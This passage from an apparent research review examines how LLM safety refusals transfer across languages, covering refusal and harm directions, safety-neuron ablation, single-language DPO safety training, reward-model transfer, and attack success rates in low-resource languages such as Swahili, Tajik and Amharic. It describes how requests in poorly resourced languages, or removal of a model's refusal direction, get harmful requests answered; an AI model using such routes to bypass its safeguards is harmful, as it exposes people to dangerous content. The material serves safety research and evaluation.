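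A lower score could be due to scarce data, distance from English or both, because eight of the ten high-resource languages are Indo-European but only one of the six low-resource languages is. That language, Sinhala, had no consistent advantage over the other five. Its refusal rate was the second highest of the six in Qwen and Llama, and the fourth highest in Gemma.

### Where a shifted threshold falls short

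Signal detection theory offers a way to check whether a shifted threshold is enough to explain the refusals. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. The separation, d′, measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and the threshold, *c*, is higher when the model refuses less readily. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses these measures to study the effect of adding an image to a request, but they can also be used to compare languages.

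In Aziz and colleagues' data, Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests and 0.8% of harmless ones in Swahili, for a d′ of 2.12 and a *c* of 1.35. In Amharic, it refused 9.8% of harmful requests and 7.0% of harmless ones, for a d′ of 0.18 and a *c* of 1.38. The refusal thresholds (*c*) are almost equal, but in Amharic Llama's refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful.

If a model refused whenever the harm score passed a threshold, lowering all the scores by the same amount would change *c* but not d′. An AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, so a d′ of 0.18 suggests that much of the signal in Amharic never affects Llama's decision. Labeling errors may explain some of the gap. GPT-4o-mini, which labeled the responses, was more likely to mistake an answer for a refusal than a refusal for an answer, and a few such mistakes matter when refusals are rare.

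The failures that remained after the correction also point to more than one cause. In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had wrongly judged the request harmless. In 68% of Qwen's, the classifier had correctly judged the request harmful, but the model answered even after the program added the direction.

### From the signal to the refusal

In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found separate directions for harm and refusal. They computed the harm direction from activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the refusal direction from activations as the model refused or complied. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in any layer. Wang and colleagues allow for a similar distinction and note that their analysis covers only the refusal stage.

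The harm direction was largely the same across languages. In layer 11, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the directions for the Indian languages, both those related to English (Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi) and those unrelated to it (Tamil and Malayalam). The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, whose directions had lengths of 22 to 25 before being scaled to length 1, compared with 37 for English.

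The languages diverged in later layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialized subnetworks, or experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely associated with harmful requests. English shared five to seven of these with each Indian language in layer 11, but at most two in the last layer. Safety training in English could therefore strengthen experts that requests in Hindi or Tamil seldom reach.

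Adding the harm direction as Sarvam-30B wrote each token made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. This supports the idea that the model had detected the harm but answered anyway. But its developers designed it for Indian languages, so it probably handles them much better than most models handle Khmer or Twi. It also does most of its reasoning in English, which may make its harm direction unusually similar across languages.

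In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for shared parts at a smaller scale and identified "shared safety neurons", which make up less than 0.3% of a model's neurons and matter for refusal both in English and in another language. When they disabled these neurons in Qwen3-8B, the average ASR in six other languages rose from 18% to 28%, while disabling random neurons had almost no effect. Languages that shared more safety neurons with English had lower ASRs. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for connections between such neurons. Neither paper tests whether the overlap depends on a language's distance from English or on how much text the language has.

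### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong and colleagues found much less sharing than Wang and colleagues. They computed a direction from English requests and another from requests in each African language, and measured how much of the English direction the second one reproduced:

retained component = (r_English · r_target) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100%

It is 100% if the two are identical, 0% if they are perpendicular, and negative if harmful requests in the target language move the activations away from the English harmful ones. For direct translations, the values in layer 16 were:

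| Language | Family | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Afro-Asiatic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | Afro-Asiatic | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | Niger–Congo | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | Niger–Congo | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. The exception, Swahili in Llama, is hard to explain by distance, because Swahili's distance from English is the same whichever of the three models is tested. Differences in the models' training are a more likely cause.

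The retained component can be low because the target direction is shorter than the English one or because it points a different way. Dividing the retained component by the cosine similarity between the two directions gives the target direction's length relative to the English one. In Llama, the four African directions are between 48% and 59% as long as the English one, so length hardly distinguishes Swahili from the others. Swahili differs mainly in pointing closer to the English direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.12 for Twi and slightly negative values for Hausa and Amharic.

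Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the requests to suit local culture. These versions gave similar results, with a retained component of 27.7% for Swahili in Llama and less than 7% in every other case. Unfamiliar cultural references therefore don't seem to be the main problem.

These findings conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Swahili and Amharic in Llama and Qwen2.5. A negative retained component means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction, whereas an AUC well above 0.5 normally means that they score higher. The choice of layer may explain the conflict in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues used layer 10, but it is a less likely explanation in Qwen2.5, where they used layer 15.

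The choice of requests may matter more, because Aziz and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which probably differ in topic and style as well as in harm. A direction that reflects style could separate the two sets in any language. But their best classifier for Gemma had a balanced accuracy of 93% on MultiJail, a different set of requests. The classifier for Llama had 77%.

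The refusal rates give some support to both groups. Among the four combinations of model and language that they have in common, Llama in Swahili has by far the highest retained component and the highest d′, at 2.12, while the others are at 0.60 or less. This suggests that sharing the English direction helps a model refuse the right requests, though with only four cases it may be a coincidence.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

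Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B on three languages that differ in family and amount of available text. Belarusian (Slavic) and Tajik (Iranian) are Indo-European, and Bashkir is Turkic. All three use Cyrillic. Resource classes in the table run from 0 to 5, with 5 for languages with the most resources.

| Language | Family | Resource class | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
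|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | 5 | 4.9% | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | Indo-European | 3 | 24.7% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | Niger–Congo | 2 | 61.5% | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | Turkic | 1 | 87.9% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | Indo-European | 1 | 92.0% | 0.07 |

Language family predicts the refusals poorly. Tajik is related to English, but the model answered more harmful requests in Tajik than in Yoruba or Bashkir, which are not. Resource class perfectly fits the ranking of the languages by refusals. So does basic word order, because English, Belarusian and Yoruba put the verb before the object, while Bashkir and Tajik put the verb last. Five languages are too few to tell these explanations apart.

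Ivanova then removed each language's refusal direction while the model answered requests in every language. The percentages are the shares of harmful requests it answered:

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
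| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |

Since the model already answered most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, there was little room for an increase. Ivanova allowed for this by calculating how much of the possible increase occurred:

effect = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

She concludes that directions from English and Belarusian transfer broadly, while those from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect any language. That is too strong for Tajik, whose direction produced 63% of the possible increase in Belarusian and 30% in English, compared with 26% and 1% for Bashkir. Tajik's direction could have transferred better than Bashkir's because Tajik belongs to the same language family as English and Belarusian, but the choice of layer could also explain the difference. She extracted the directions at layer 30, whereas the Bashkir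 direction was most similar to the English one in layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik direction in layers 20 to 25. Comparing languages at a single layer may therefore underestimate how much they share.

Adding the English direction showed no such advantage. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and from 25% to 1% in Belarusian.

These results come from one model and machine translations, which Ivanova checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. Translation errors could be more common in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian.

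Closeness to a language other than English may also matter. Belarusian is similar in vocabulary and grammar to Russian, a language in which models have abundant training text and usually refuse harmful requests. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, which has much more text, but Persian uses the Arabic script rather than Cyrillic, so the two share few tokens. If a model refuses in Belarusian partly because the language resembles Russian, distance from the nearest language with reliable refusals could predict transfer better than distance from English.

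## Safety training in one language, tested in others

A model that refuses harmful requests in Belarusian may have learned to do so from training in English, Russian or both. To remove this uncertainty, researchers take a model that has no safety training, or whose refusals they have disabled, train it in one source language and test it in many others. One such experiment trained in English to reduce toxic text, and another used each of 12 European languages to teach refusal.

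### English training against toxic text

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) worked mostly with base models, which have had only pretraining and continue a text instead of answering it. They used 24,576 English examples, each pairing a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt, and trained the models to favor the harmless one with direct preference optimization (DPO).

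They then gave the models about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. A prompt counted as a failure if a classifier rated at least one continuation toxic. The failure rates, averaged over the 17 languages, were:

| Model | Before training | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
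| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers updated less than 2% of these models' parameters to save computing power. Training the smaller BLOOM model this way also weakened the effect.

To find out why training in English worked in other languages, Li and colleagues used English prompts to identify 36 neurons, out of mGPT's 196,608, that promote toxic words. Suppressing those neurons reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1. After training in English, the same neurons were less active in every language.

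Earlier studies had found much weaker transfer for refusing harmful requests, perhaps because refusal depends less on particular words.

### Sentence retrieval as a predictor

Toxicity fell more in some languages than in others. Li and colleagues tried to predict the differences from how well mGPT matches sentences across languages. They took 200 prompts in English and another language and, for each prompt in the other language, looked for the English prompt with the most similar activations:

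retrieval accuracy = prompts matched to their own translation ÷ prompts tested

For mGPT, retrieval accuracy averaged over all of the model's layers had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation in that reduction between languages. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.66 for the two BLOOM models and 0.78 for Llama 2.

Romance and Germanic languages had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest reductions. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions. Li and colleagues point out that the first group shares an alphabet, a basic word order and many related words with English. But these four languages also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of data volume.

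Czech is the most informative of the four languages. Like English, it is Indo-European, uses the Latin alphabet and usually puts the verb before the object. If distance from English were the main cause, Czech should have gained much more than Korean, but it did not. A shortage of Czech text explains this more easily, though one language is weak evidence.

Retrieval accuracy can't separate the two causes either, because both affect it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with separately trained models, representations of two languages matched better with more training text and worse with greater syntactic distance. Retrieval accuracy is still useful because a developer can measure it before safety training. It has not been tested for toxicity in low-resource languages, which the classifier did not support.

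### Twelve source languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues varied the language used for safety training. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers two Germanic languages (English and German), four Romance (French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese), four Slavic (Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian) and two Baltic (Lithuanian and Latvian). They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, so it answered most harmful requests in most of the languages. They trained 12 copies with DPO, each on 2,889 pairs of answers in one language, and tested every copy on 1,400 requests in each language.

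The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in seven of the 12 target languages. The last column is each model's average over the 11 languages it was not trained in.

| Source language | English | Italian | Spanish | Czech | Slovak | Lithuanian | Latvian | Average, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 74.7 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 53.9 | – |
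| English | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| German | 3.9 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 15.1 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| French | 1.1 | 13.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Italian | 3.7 | 4.7 | 12.4 | 7.6 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 25.8 | 11.4 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 8.9 |
| Portuguese | 5.3 | 13.9 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 26.1 | 12.1 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 19.6 | 8.6 |
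| Czech | 10.5 | 15.5 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| Slovak | 17.6 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 11.7 |
| Slovenian | 18.2 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 11.6 |
| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 14.1 | 18.6 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 22.0 |

Training in any one source language reduced the ASR in every target language, but English training reduced it most. In seven of the other 11 languages, English training reduced the ASR more than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the ASR was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

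Transfer also depended heavily on direction. Training in English left an attack success rate of 6.2% in Latvian, while training in Latvian left a rate of 35.0% in English. As in the pretraining experiments by Longpre and colleagues, distance can't explain this asymmetry.

These results favor the hypothesis that English has a special position in the model over the idea that safety training spreads best to nearby languages. The large amount of English in pretraining is a likely reason, and better training examples are a less likely one. A reviewer checked 100 pairs in each language and judged the rejected answer dangerous in 93 of the English pairs, 92 of the Slovenian pairs and only 63 of the French pairs, yet French was the second-best source and Slovenian was one of the weaker ones.

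### Do related languages help each other?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Their main evidence is that the attack success rates in two related languages rise and fall together as the source language changes.

ASRs in closely related target languages do move together, but so do those in less closely related ones. Across the 12 models, the correlation between ASRs is 0.97 for Spanish and Portuguese, 0.94 for Polish and Czech, and 0.95 for Polish and Spanish. (These correlations and the adjusted figures below are this report's own calculations from the paper's published ASRs.) Some source languages work well for almost every target language and others for almost none, so the ASRs in nearly any two target languages will be correlated.

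A more direct test is to compare English with a close relative as the training language. For all ten Romance, Slavic and Baltic languages, training in English gave a lower ASR than training in any other language of the same branch. Lithuanian is the closest living relative of Latvian, but training in Lithuanian left an ASR of 13.8% in Latvian, compared with 6.2% after training in English. Training in Latvian left an ASR of 18.0% in Lithuanian, compared with 3.4% after training in English.

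English may win simply because it is a strong source for every language. To see whether relatives have any advantage, one can compare each result with what would be expected from the general strength of the source and the general difficulty of the target:

expected ASR = source average + target average − overall average

Models trained in Lithuanian had an average ASR of 15.1%, the average for all models tested in Latvian was 16.8%, and the overall average was 9.7%. The expected ASR for models trained in Lithuanian and tested in Latvian is therefore 15.1 + 16.8 − 9.7, or 22.2%. The actual ASR was 8.4 points lower. It was also 7.5 points lower than expected for models trained in Portuguese and tested in Spanish, but 9.6 points higher for models trained in French and tested in Italian.

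This adjustment also removes much of the confound between distance and data. The amount of Latvian text is the same whichever source language a researcher chooses, so the Latvian average already includes its effect. The relationship between Latvian and Lithuanian is specific to that pair, so adjusting for the averages doesn't remove its effect.

The simple formula has one flaw. Its averages include the 12 cases in which the source and target are the same language, where the average ASR was only 3.2%, compared with 10.3% elsewhere. A better version leaves those cases out and fits the remaining 132 results with one number for each source and one for each target:

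expected ASR = *m* + *s*(source) + *t*(target)

Here *m* is the overall average, and least squares gives the values of *s* and *t* that bring the expected ASRs as close as possible to the actual ones. The deviation for Lithuanian to Latvian becomes −11.0 points, for Portuguese to Spanish −7.7 and for French to Italian +9.8. The averages by branch are:

| Source and target | Number of pairs | Average deviation from expected ASR |
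|---|---|---|
| Both Germanic | 2 | −1.0 |
| Both Romance | 12 | 0.0 |
| Both Slavic | 12 | −1.5 |
| Both Baltic | 2 | −10.0 |
| All pairs within a branch | 28 | −1.4 |
| All pairs across branches | 104 | +0.4 |

Language pairs within a branch did better than other pairs by 1.8 points on average. Nineteen of the 28 related pairs had a lower ASR than expected, including ten of the 12 Slavic pairs, so a small benefit from relatedness is plausible. But the two Baltic pairs account for half of that benefit. Without them, ASR for related pairs averages 0.8 points below expected.

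The result also depends on whether Baltic and Slavic are treated as one branch. Most linguists group them together as Balto-Slavic. Transfer between a Baltic and a Slavic language was 1.2 points worse than expected, and counting those pairs as related changes the average for related pairs from −1.4 to −0.5.

The source and target numbers account for about two thirds of the variation among the 132 results. Whether two languages belong to the same branch accounts for less than 4% of the rest. Some pairs from different branches deviate as much as the Baltic ones. The ASR was 13.0 points higher than expected for Italian to Slovak and 8.5 points lower than expected for Latvian to German.

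Relatedness therefore mattered much less than the choice of source language. However, the experiment tested closeness to the source language, so it provides little evidence about distance from English in particular. The target numbers already include any general tendency for languages far from English to be harder. All 12 languages are also Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so the experiment doesn't cover the much larger distances between English and languages such as Korean or Zulu.

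### Reasons for caution about the 8B results

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained only one model per source language. With 1,400 test requests, a different random sample of requests would usually change an ASR by no more than a point or two, but retraining the model could change it by more. The paper also gives two different ASRs for the original Llama 8B model in Polish, 2.3% in one table and 13.2% in another, without explaining why. A deviation of a few points for any one language pair is therefore weak evidence.

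The languages also started from different ASRs after the refusal direction was removed, 79% in Polish but only 26% in German, so German had much less room to improve. Language models generated the test requests separately in each language, so the requests were not translations of one another. The target numbers in the adjusted comparison correct for general differences of this kind, but not for a source language that happens to suit one set of requests.

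A more serious problem is that the retrained models often replied in a different language from the request. The model trained in French had an ASR of 1.9% in Slovak, but only 8% of its replies were in Slovak. The model trained in Italian had an ASR of 25.3%, and 79% of its replies were in Slovak. Across the 11 models trained in a language other than Slovak, the correlation between the share of replies in Slovak and the ASR in Slovak is 0.74.

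One possible reason is that these models learned to refuse mainly in English, so more refusals meant fewer replies in Slovak. A refusal in English is still safe, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned to refuse in Slovak. The best example of transfer between related languages has the same problem, because only 11% of the Lithuanian-trained model's replies to Latvian requests were in Latvian. The rest may have been in English or Lithuanian. If many were in Lithuanian, the model may have treated Latvian as a form of Lithuanian.

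English training may also have damaged the 8B model. The researchers gave it simple harmless tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness. The average score in the six Slavic and Baltic languages was 2.1 before training and 1.1 after English training. In Latvian it was 1.02 after English training. The low ASR in Latvian may therefore be partly because the model had become bad at answering anything in Latvian, or because it refused harmless requests too. The paper gives no such scores for models trained in any other single language, so it is unclear whether English training lowered them more than training in other languages did.

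English training worked at least as well against toxic text in Slavic and Baltic languages as in Germanic and Romance ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the English-trained 8B model on RTP-LX, the set of toxic prompts that Li and colleagues also used. On average, the model's output was harmful 1.6% of the time in the Germanic and Romance languages and 0.4% of the time in the Slavic and Baltic ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that English training against toxicity transfers broadly, although the loss of ability may have contributed here too.

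### Czech and Slovak in the 70B model

The researchers also retrained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on English alone and on three combinations of languages. The model almost always replied in the language of the request, so replies in a different language do not affect its results.

Czech and Slovak are so similar that their speakers can usually understand each other, and they are about equally far from English in grammar, vocabulary and family. But Czech has considerably more text on the web, which makes the pair a useful comparison in this model. If only distance from English mattered, the attack success rates in the two languages should be nearly the same.

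| Llama model | ASR in Czech | ASR in Slovak |
|---|---|---|
| Original 8B | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| 8B retrained in English | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Original 70B | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 70B with refusal removed | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| 70B retrained in English | 3.2% | 13.5% |
| 70B retrained in six Germanic and Romance languages | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 70B retrained in all languages except English | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 70B retrained in all 12 languages | 0.5% | 0.7% |

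After safety training in English, the 70B model's attack success rate was four times as high in Slovak as in Czech. The gap was smaller after training in six languages and disappeared when training included Czech and Slovak. This pattern is consistent with refusal transferring less well to languages with less text, even when their distance from English is the same.

The original models had no such gap, and the English-trained 8B model had only a small one. The gap also comes from a single training run. Among the Slavic languages, the ASR after English training rises as the amount of web text falls, from 2.1% in Polish to 19.8% in Slovenian. Data volume explains the other languages less well. The ASR was only 8.2% in Lithuanian and 7.5% in Latvian, which have less text than Slovak.

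The 70B results are the main support for Krasnodębska and colleagues' conclusion that English training alone is not enough. The average ASR was 5.1% after English training and 0.5% after training in all 12 languages. However, the multilingual model was also trained on 12 times as many examples. To learn how much the additional languages helped, the researchers would have to train another model on an equally large set of English examples.

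### Reward models

Developers often train a separate reward model to score a chatbot's answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, usually with a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If a reward model trained in English can also recognize safe answers in Korean, developers may not need to collect preferences in Korean.

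Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, trained reward models on the same preference data in five languages and tested each in all five. In the safety part of the test, the model had to give a higher score to the safer or more appropriate of two answers. The accuracies for reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B were:

| Source language | English | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
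|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.2% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Spanish | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 84.0% | 82.9% |
| Italian | 88.4% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| Korean | 84.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Chinese | 85.5% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 79.7% | 81.2% |

Accuracy was lower in Korean and Chinese, as distance from English would predict. But how close the training language was to the test language hardly mattered. Training in any of the three European languages gave higher accuracy in Korean than training in Korean did, and training in Italian gave the highest accuracy in Chinese. A simple formula using the average accuracy for each training language and each test language predicts every accuracy in the table to within 1.8 points.

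Hong and colleagues suggest that English is a good source because training in it disturbs the original model's representations the least, whereas training in Korean disturbs them the most. Translation could also be the reason, because the researchers machine-translated all the non-English training data from English and translated the test as well. Errors in the Korean and Chinese translations would make those languages look like both poor sources and difficult targets.

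In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by using people's ratings of summaries written in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They trained a reward model on the ratings for each language and used each model to improve summaries in all six. A larger language model then compared the results with summaries made without a reward model.

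In one experiment, a model wrote 64 summaries of a text and a reward model chose the best. The English reward model was the most effective in all six languages. In Turkish, for example, the chosen summary won 67% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on English ratings and 60% when it was trained on Turkish ones. When the researchers instead trained the summarizer with reinforcement learning, English summaries improved most with the Vietnamese reward model. The best source language can therefore change with the method, even if the languages and ratings stay the same.

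They also tested whether structural similarity predicted success. For each of 123 features in WALS, they compared language pairs that shared a value with pairs that did not. Four features were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Ranking the languages by amount of pretraining text did not match their ranking by usefulness as sources either. With only six languages, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of distance or pretraining data. It also tested judgments of summaries, which are quite different from judgments of whether an answer is safe.

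*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested how well 50 existing reward models handled cultural knowledge. The models did better and were more consistent in languages the paper classes as high-resource, including English and Chinese, than in languages such as Thai and Vietnamese. This points toward data volume rather than language family, since Chinese is about as unrelated to English as Thai is.

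### Newer training experiments

English is not the best source for every kind of training. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to train nine models on reasoning problems in 11 languages, one language at a time. On French problems of the kinds used in training, French training raised accuracy by 25.6 percentage points, Spanish training by 24.6 and English training by 21.8. For Italian, which was not a training language, the best sources were Spanish (25.8 points) and French (25.0), compared with 22.1 for English.

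Related languages thus had a modest advantage over English, unlike in the refusal experiment. This may be because the reasoning models all had to work out their answers in English, whatever the problem's language. They already got extensive practice reasoning in English, so the source language would mainly have affected how well they understood the problems.

Transfer was weaker for languages with little text. Training in Swahili raised accuracy in Swahili by 32.2 points, but training in Telugu, the next-best source, raised it by only 20.5. Telugu is unrelated to Swahili and uses a different script, so it is hard to explain its second place by how close the two languages are.

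Safety training also works less well in Swahili. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares methods for transferring safety from a high-resource language, usually English, to other languages. After DPO, one model's attack success rate was 8.9% in Italian and Thai, 10.5% in Korean and 94.9% in Swahili. Another model's rate was 2.9% in Italian, 1.9% in Thai and Korean, and 53.3% in Swahili.

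Distance from English does not explain this pattern well. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet and has the same basic word order as English, while Korean differs from English in both respects. The shortage of Swahili text is a better explanation. But the models may have had safety training in Thai or Korean before the experiment.

Even when safety training comes mainly from high-resource languages, adding examples in other languages seems to help. When Miao and colleagues limited their method to high-resource languages, it did worse than the full version on both benchmarks and in both models they tried.

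## Attack success set against distance

*Além da Distância Linguística* ("Beyond Linguistic Distance"; da Silva and Westphall, 2026) is the most direct published test of whether distance predicts the attack success rate (ASR). Most of the models tested gave fewer harmful answers in languages farther from the one they specialize in, the opposite of what da Silva and Westphall had predicted.

### Eight models and thirteen languages

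The eight models specialize in Portuguese, Italian, Swedish or Bulgarian, with two for each language. Before the analysis, da Silva and Westphall labeled one model in each pair "strong", because it was newer or had better-documented safety training, and the other "weak". The two models in a pair also differ in size, base model and training data.

The researchers took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, an English test set with its own automated judge, and machine-translated them into 12 other languages. They removed 48 faulty translations, which left 4,021 requests for each model. A program then translated the answers back into English, and the judge scored each one from 0 to 1 for how much useful harmful content it contained. Refusals, irrelevant answers and useless answers scored 0, and any higher score counted as a successful attack.

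Distance in this study is the URIEL+ angular distance between the language of the request and the model's own language, so requests in the model's own language have a distance of 0. Most distances are from Portuguese, Italian, Swedish or Bulgarian, and only those for a separate reference model are from English.

Da Silva and Westphall also measured how well each model handles each language, using the reading-comprehension test Belebele:

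specialization = ½ × z(accuracy) + ½ × z(consistency)

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in that language. Consistency is the share on which it gives the same answer as in its own language. The function *z* rescales a measure to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Specialization mainly measures comprehension, despite its name.

### The regression

The main analysis is a mixed-effects logistic regression. It predicts the probability π that a given request, in a given language, gets a harmful answer from a given model:

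log(π ÷ (1 − π)) = α + δ(model) + β₁ × z(distance) + β₂ × z(specialization) + u(request) + u(language)

- π ÷ (1 − π) is the odds of a harmful answer. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3.
- α is a baseline common to all the data.
- δ(model) raises or lowers the baseline for each model, since some models give far more harmful answers than others in every language.
- β₁ is the effect of distance. Da Silva and Westphall predicted that it would be positive.
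- β₂ is the effect of specialization. They predicted that it would be negative.
- u(request) allows some requests to succeed more often than others.
- u(language) does the same for languages.

The last term is specific to each language, so Swahili's term absorbs most of the effect of anything about Swahili that affects all eight models alike, such as its small share of the web or its distance from English. The estimate of β₁ then depends largely on comparisons between models, such as whether requests in Danish succeed less often against a Bulgarian model than against a Swedish one. This removes much of the confound with data volume, but it also leaves β₁ with almost no information about distance from English.

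### A negative effect of distance

An increase of one standard deviation in distance multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by an estimated 0.89 (β₁ = −0.117; 95% interval for the odds ratio, 0.85 to 0.93). For example, a 50% probability of a harmful answer would fall to 47%.

The odds ratio for specialization was 3.11, so an increase of one standard deviation would raise a 50% probability to 76%. Models gave more harmful answers in languages they understood better. Da Silva and Westphall had also predicted that distance would be the stronger of the two predictors, but it was much weaker.

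The estimate for distance is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The regression uses 31,778 answers, but they come from only about 100 combinations of model and language, and it has no term for effects specific to each combination. Requests in a model's own language also have a large influence on the estimate, because their distance is zero while all other distances lie between 0.25 and 0.60. By this report's calculation, about three quarters of the variation in distance is the difference between a model's own language and all the others. The odds ratio therefore mostly compares a model's own language with foreign ones, and is a weaker test of whether a distant foreign language differs from a near one.

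Da Silva and Westphall also calculated a rank correlation between distance and ASR for each model, and another between specialization and ASR:

| Model | Own language | ASR in own language | ASR in Swahili | Correlation with distance | Correlation with specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui-7B (weak) | Portuguese | 92% | 9% | −0.53 | 0.86 |
| Sabiá-3 (strong) | Portuguese | 5% | 36% | 0.52 | −0.67 |
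| LLaMAntino-2 (weak) | Italian | 67% | 3% | −0.72 | 0.59 |
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA (strong) | Italian | 8% | 41% | 0.16 | −0.33 |
| GPT-SW3 (weak) | Swedish | 59% | 3% | −0.68 | 0.84 |
| AI Sweden Llama-3 (strong) | Swedish | 73% | 9% | −0.56 | 0.73 |
| BgGPT-7B (weak) | Bulgarian | 90% | 13% | −0.36 | 0.67 |
| BgGPT-Gemma-2 (strong) | Bulgarian | 9% | 18% | 0.42 | −0.07 |

Attack success correlates negatively with distance for all five models that answered most harmful requests in their own language, and positively for all three that refused most of them. AI Sweden Llama-3 is labelled "strong" but behaves like the weak models. Leaving out each model's own language weakens the negative correlations, for example from −0.72 to −0.65 for LLaMAntino-2 and from −0.36 to −0.25 for BgGPT-7B, but all eight correlations keep their sign (again this report's own calculation).

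The researchers had decided in advance to count their prediction as holding only if β₁ was positive and the slope had the same sign for both models in each pair. Only the Swedish pair met the second condition, and both of its slopes were negative.

Separate regressions for the weak and strong groups each gave an odds ratio of 0.76. This seems to conflict with the three positive correlations, but the strong group also includes AI Sweden Llama-3, and the regression's language terms can account for the high attack success rates of the other three strong models in Swahili.

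### Three conditions for a harmful answer

For an attack to succeed, the model has to understand the request, comply with it and produce something usable. ASR is roughly the product of three probabilities:

ASR = P(understands) × P(complies, if it understands) × P(answer is usable, if it complies)

Weaker refusal raises the second probability, while poorer command of the language lowers the first and third. The effect on ASR depends on which change is larger.

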